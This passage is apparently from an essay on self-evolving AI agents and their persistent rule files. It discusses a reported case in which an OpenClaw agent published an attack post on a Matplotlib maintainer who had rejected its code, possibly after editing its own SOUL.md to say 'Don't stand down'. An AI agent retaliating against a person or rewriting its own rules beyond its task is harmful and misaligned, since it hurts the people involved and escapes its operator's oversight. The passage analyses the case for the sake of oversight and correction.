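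It can be hard to reconstruct how such a file changed. *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (Shambaugh, 2026) describes an OpenClaw agent that published a long post attacking Scott Shambaugh, who helps maintain the Python charting library Matplotlib, after he rejected its code. The agent's anonymous operator later released its SOUL.md file, which included the lines "Don't stand down" and "Champion Free Speech". The operator did not know when someone, or the agent itself, had added or changed these lines.

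Shambaugh thinks the operator wrote some of the file and the agent edited it, but nobody has confirmed this. He puts the chance that the agent wrote the post without direction at 75%, that the operator directed it at 20%, and that no agent was involved at 5%. The case shows that an operator who keeps no record of changes may be unable to tell which rules came from the agent, but given these doubts, it doesn't prove that an agent edited itself into bad behavior. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), a survey, finds that records of where an agent's changes came from and how to reverse them are not yet routine.

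The operator also reported switching the agent between models from several companies. If the file contributed to the attack, retraining one of those models would have left the same text in place for the others.

In some ways, text is much easier to correct than weights. An operator can compare two versions of a file line by line, delete one rule without changing the rest, and restore it if the deletion was a mistake. This takes seconds and requires no access to the model. Retraining a model to fix one behavior can change others, as the accuracy losses after model updates suggest.

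Rules stored as text are easy to overlook and copy. A bad rule may remain in a backup, a shared skill file or another agent's notes, and some playbooks also work on other models. Restoring a backup to recover from an unrelated fault can bring back a rule that someone deleted weeks earlier. A provider that retrains a model can correct it for all customers at once, but it can't edit the files customers keep on their own machines. Each customer would have to find and delete the rule separately.
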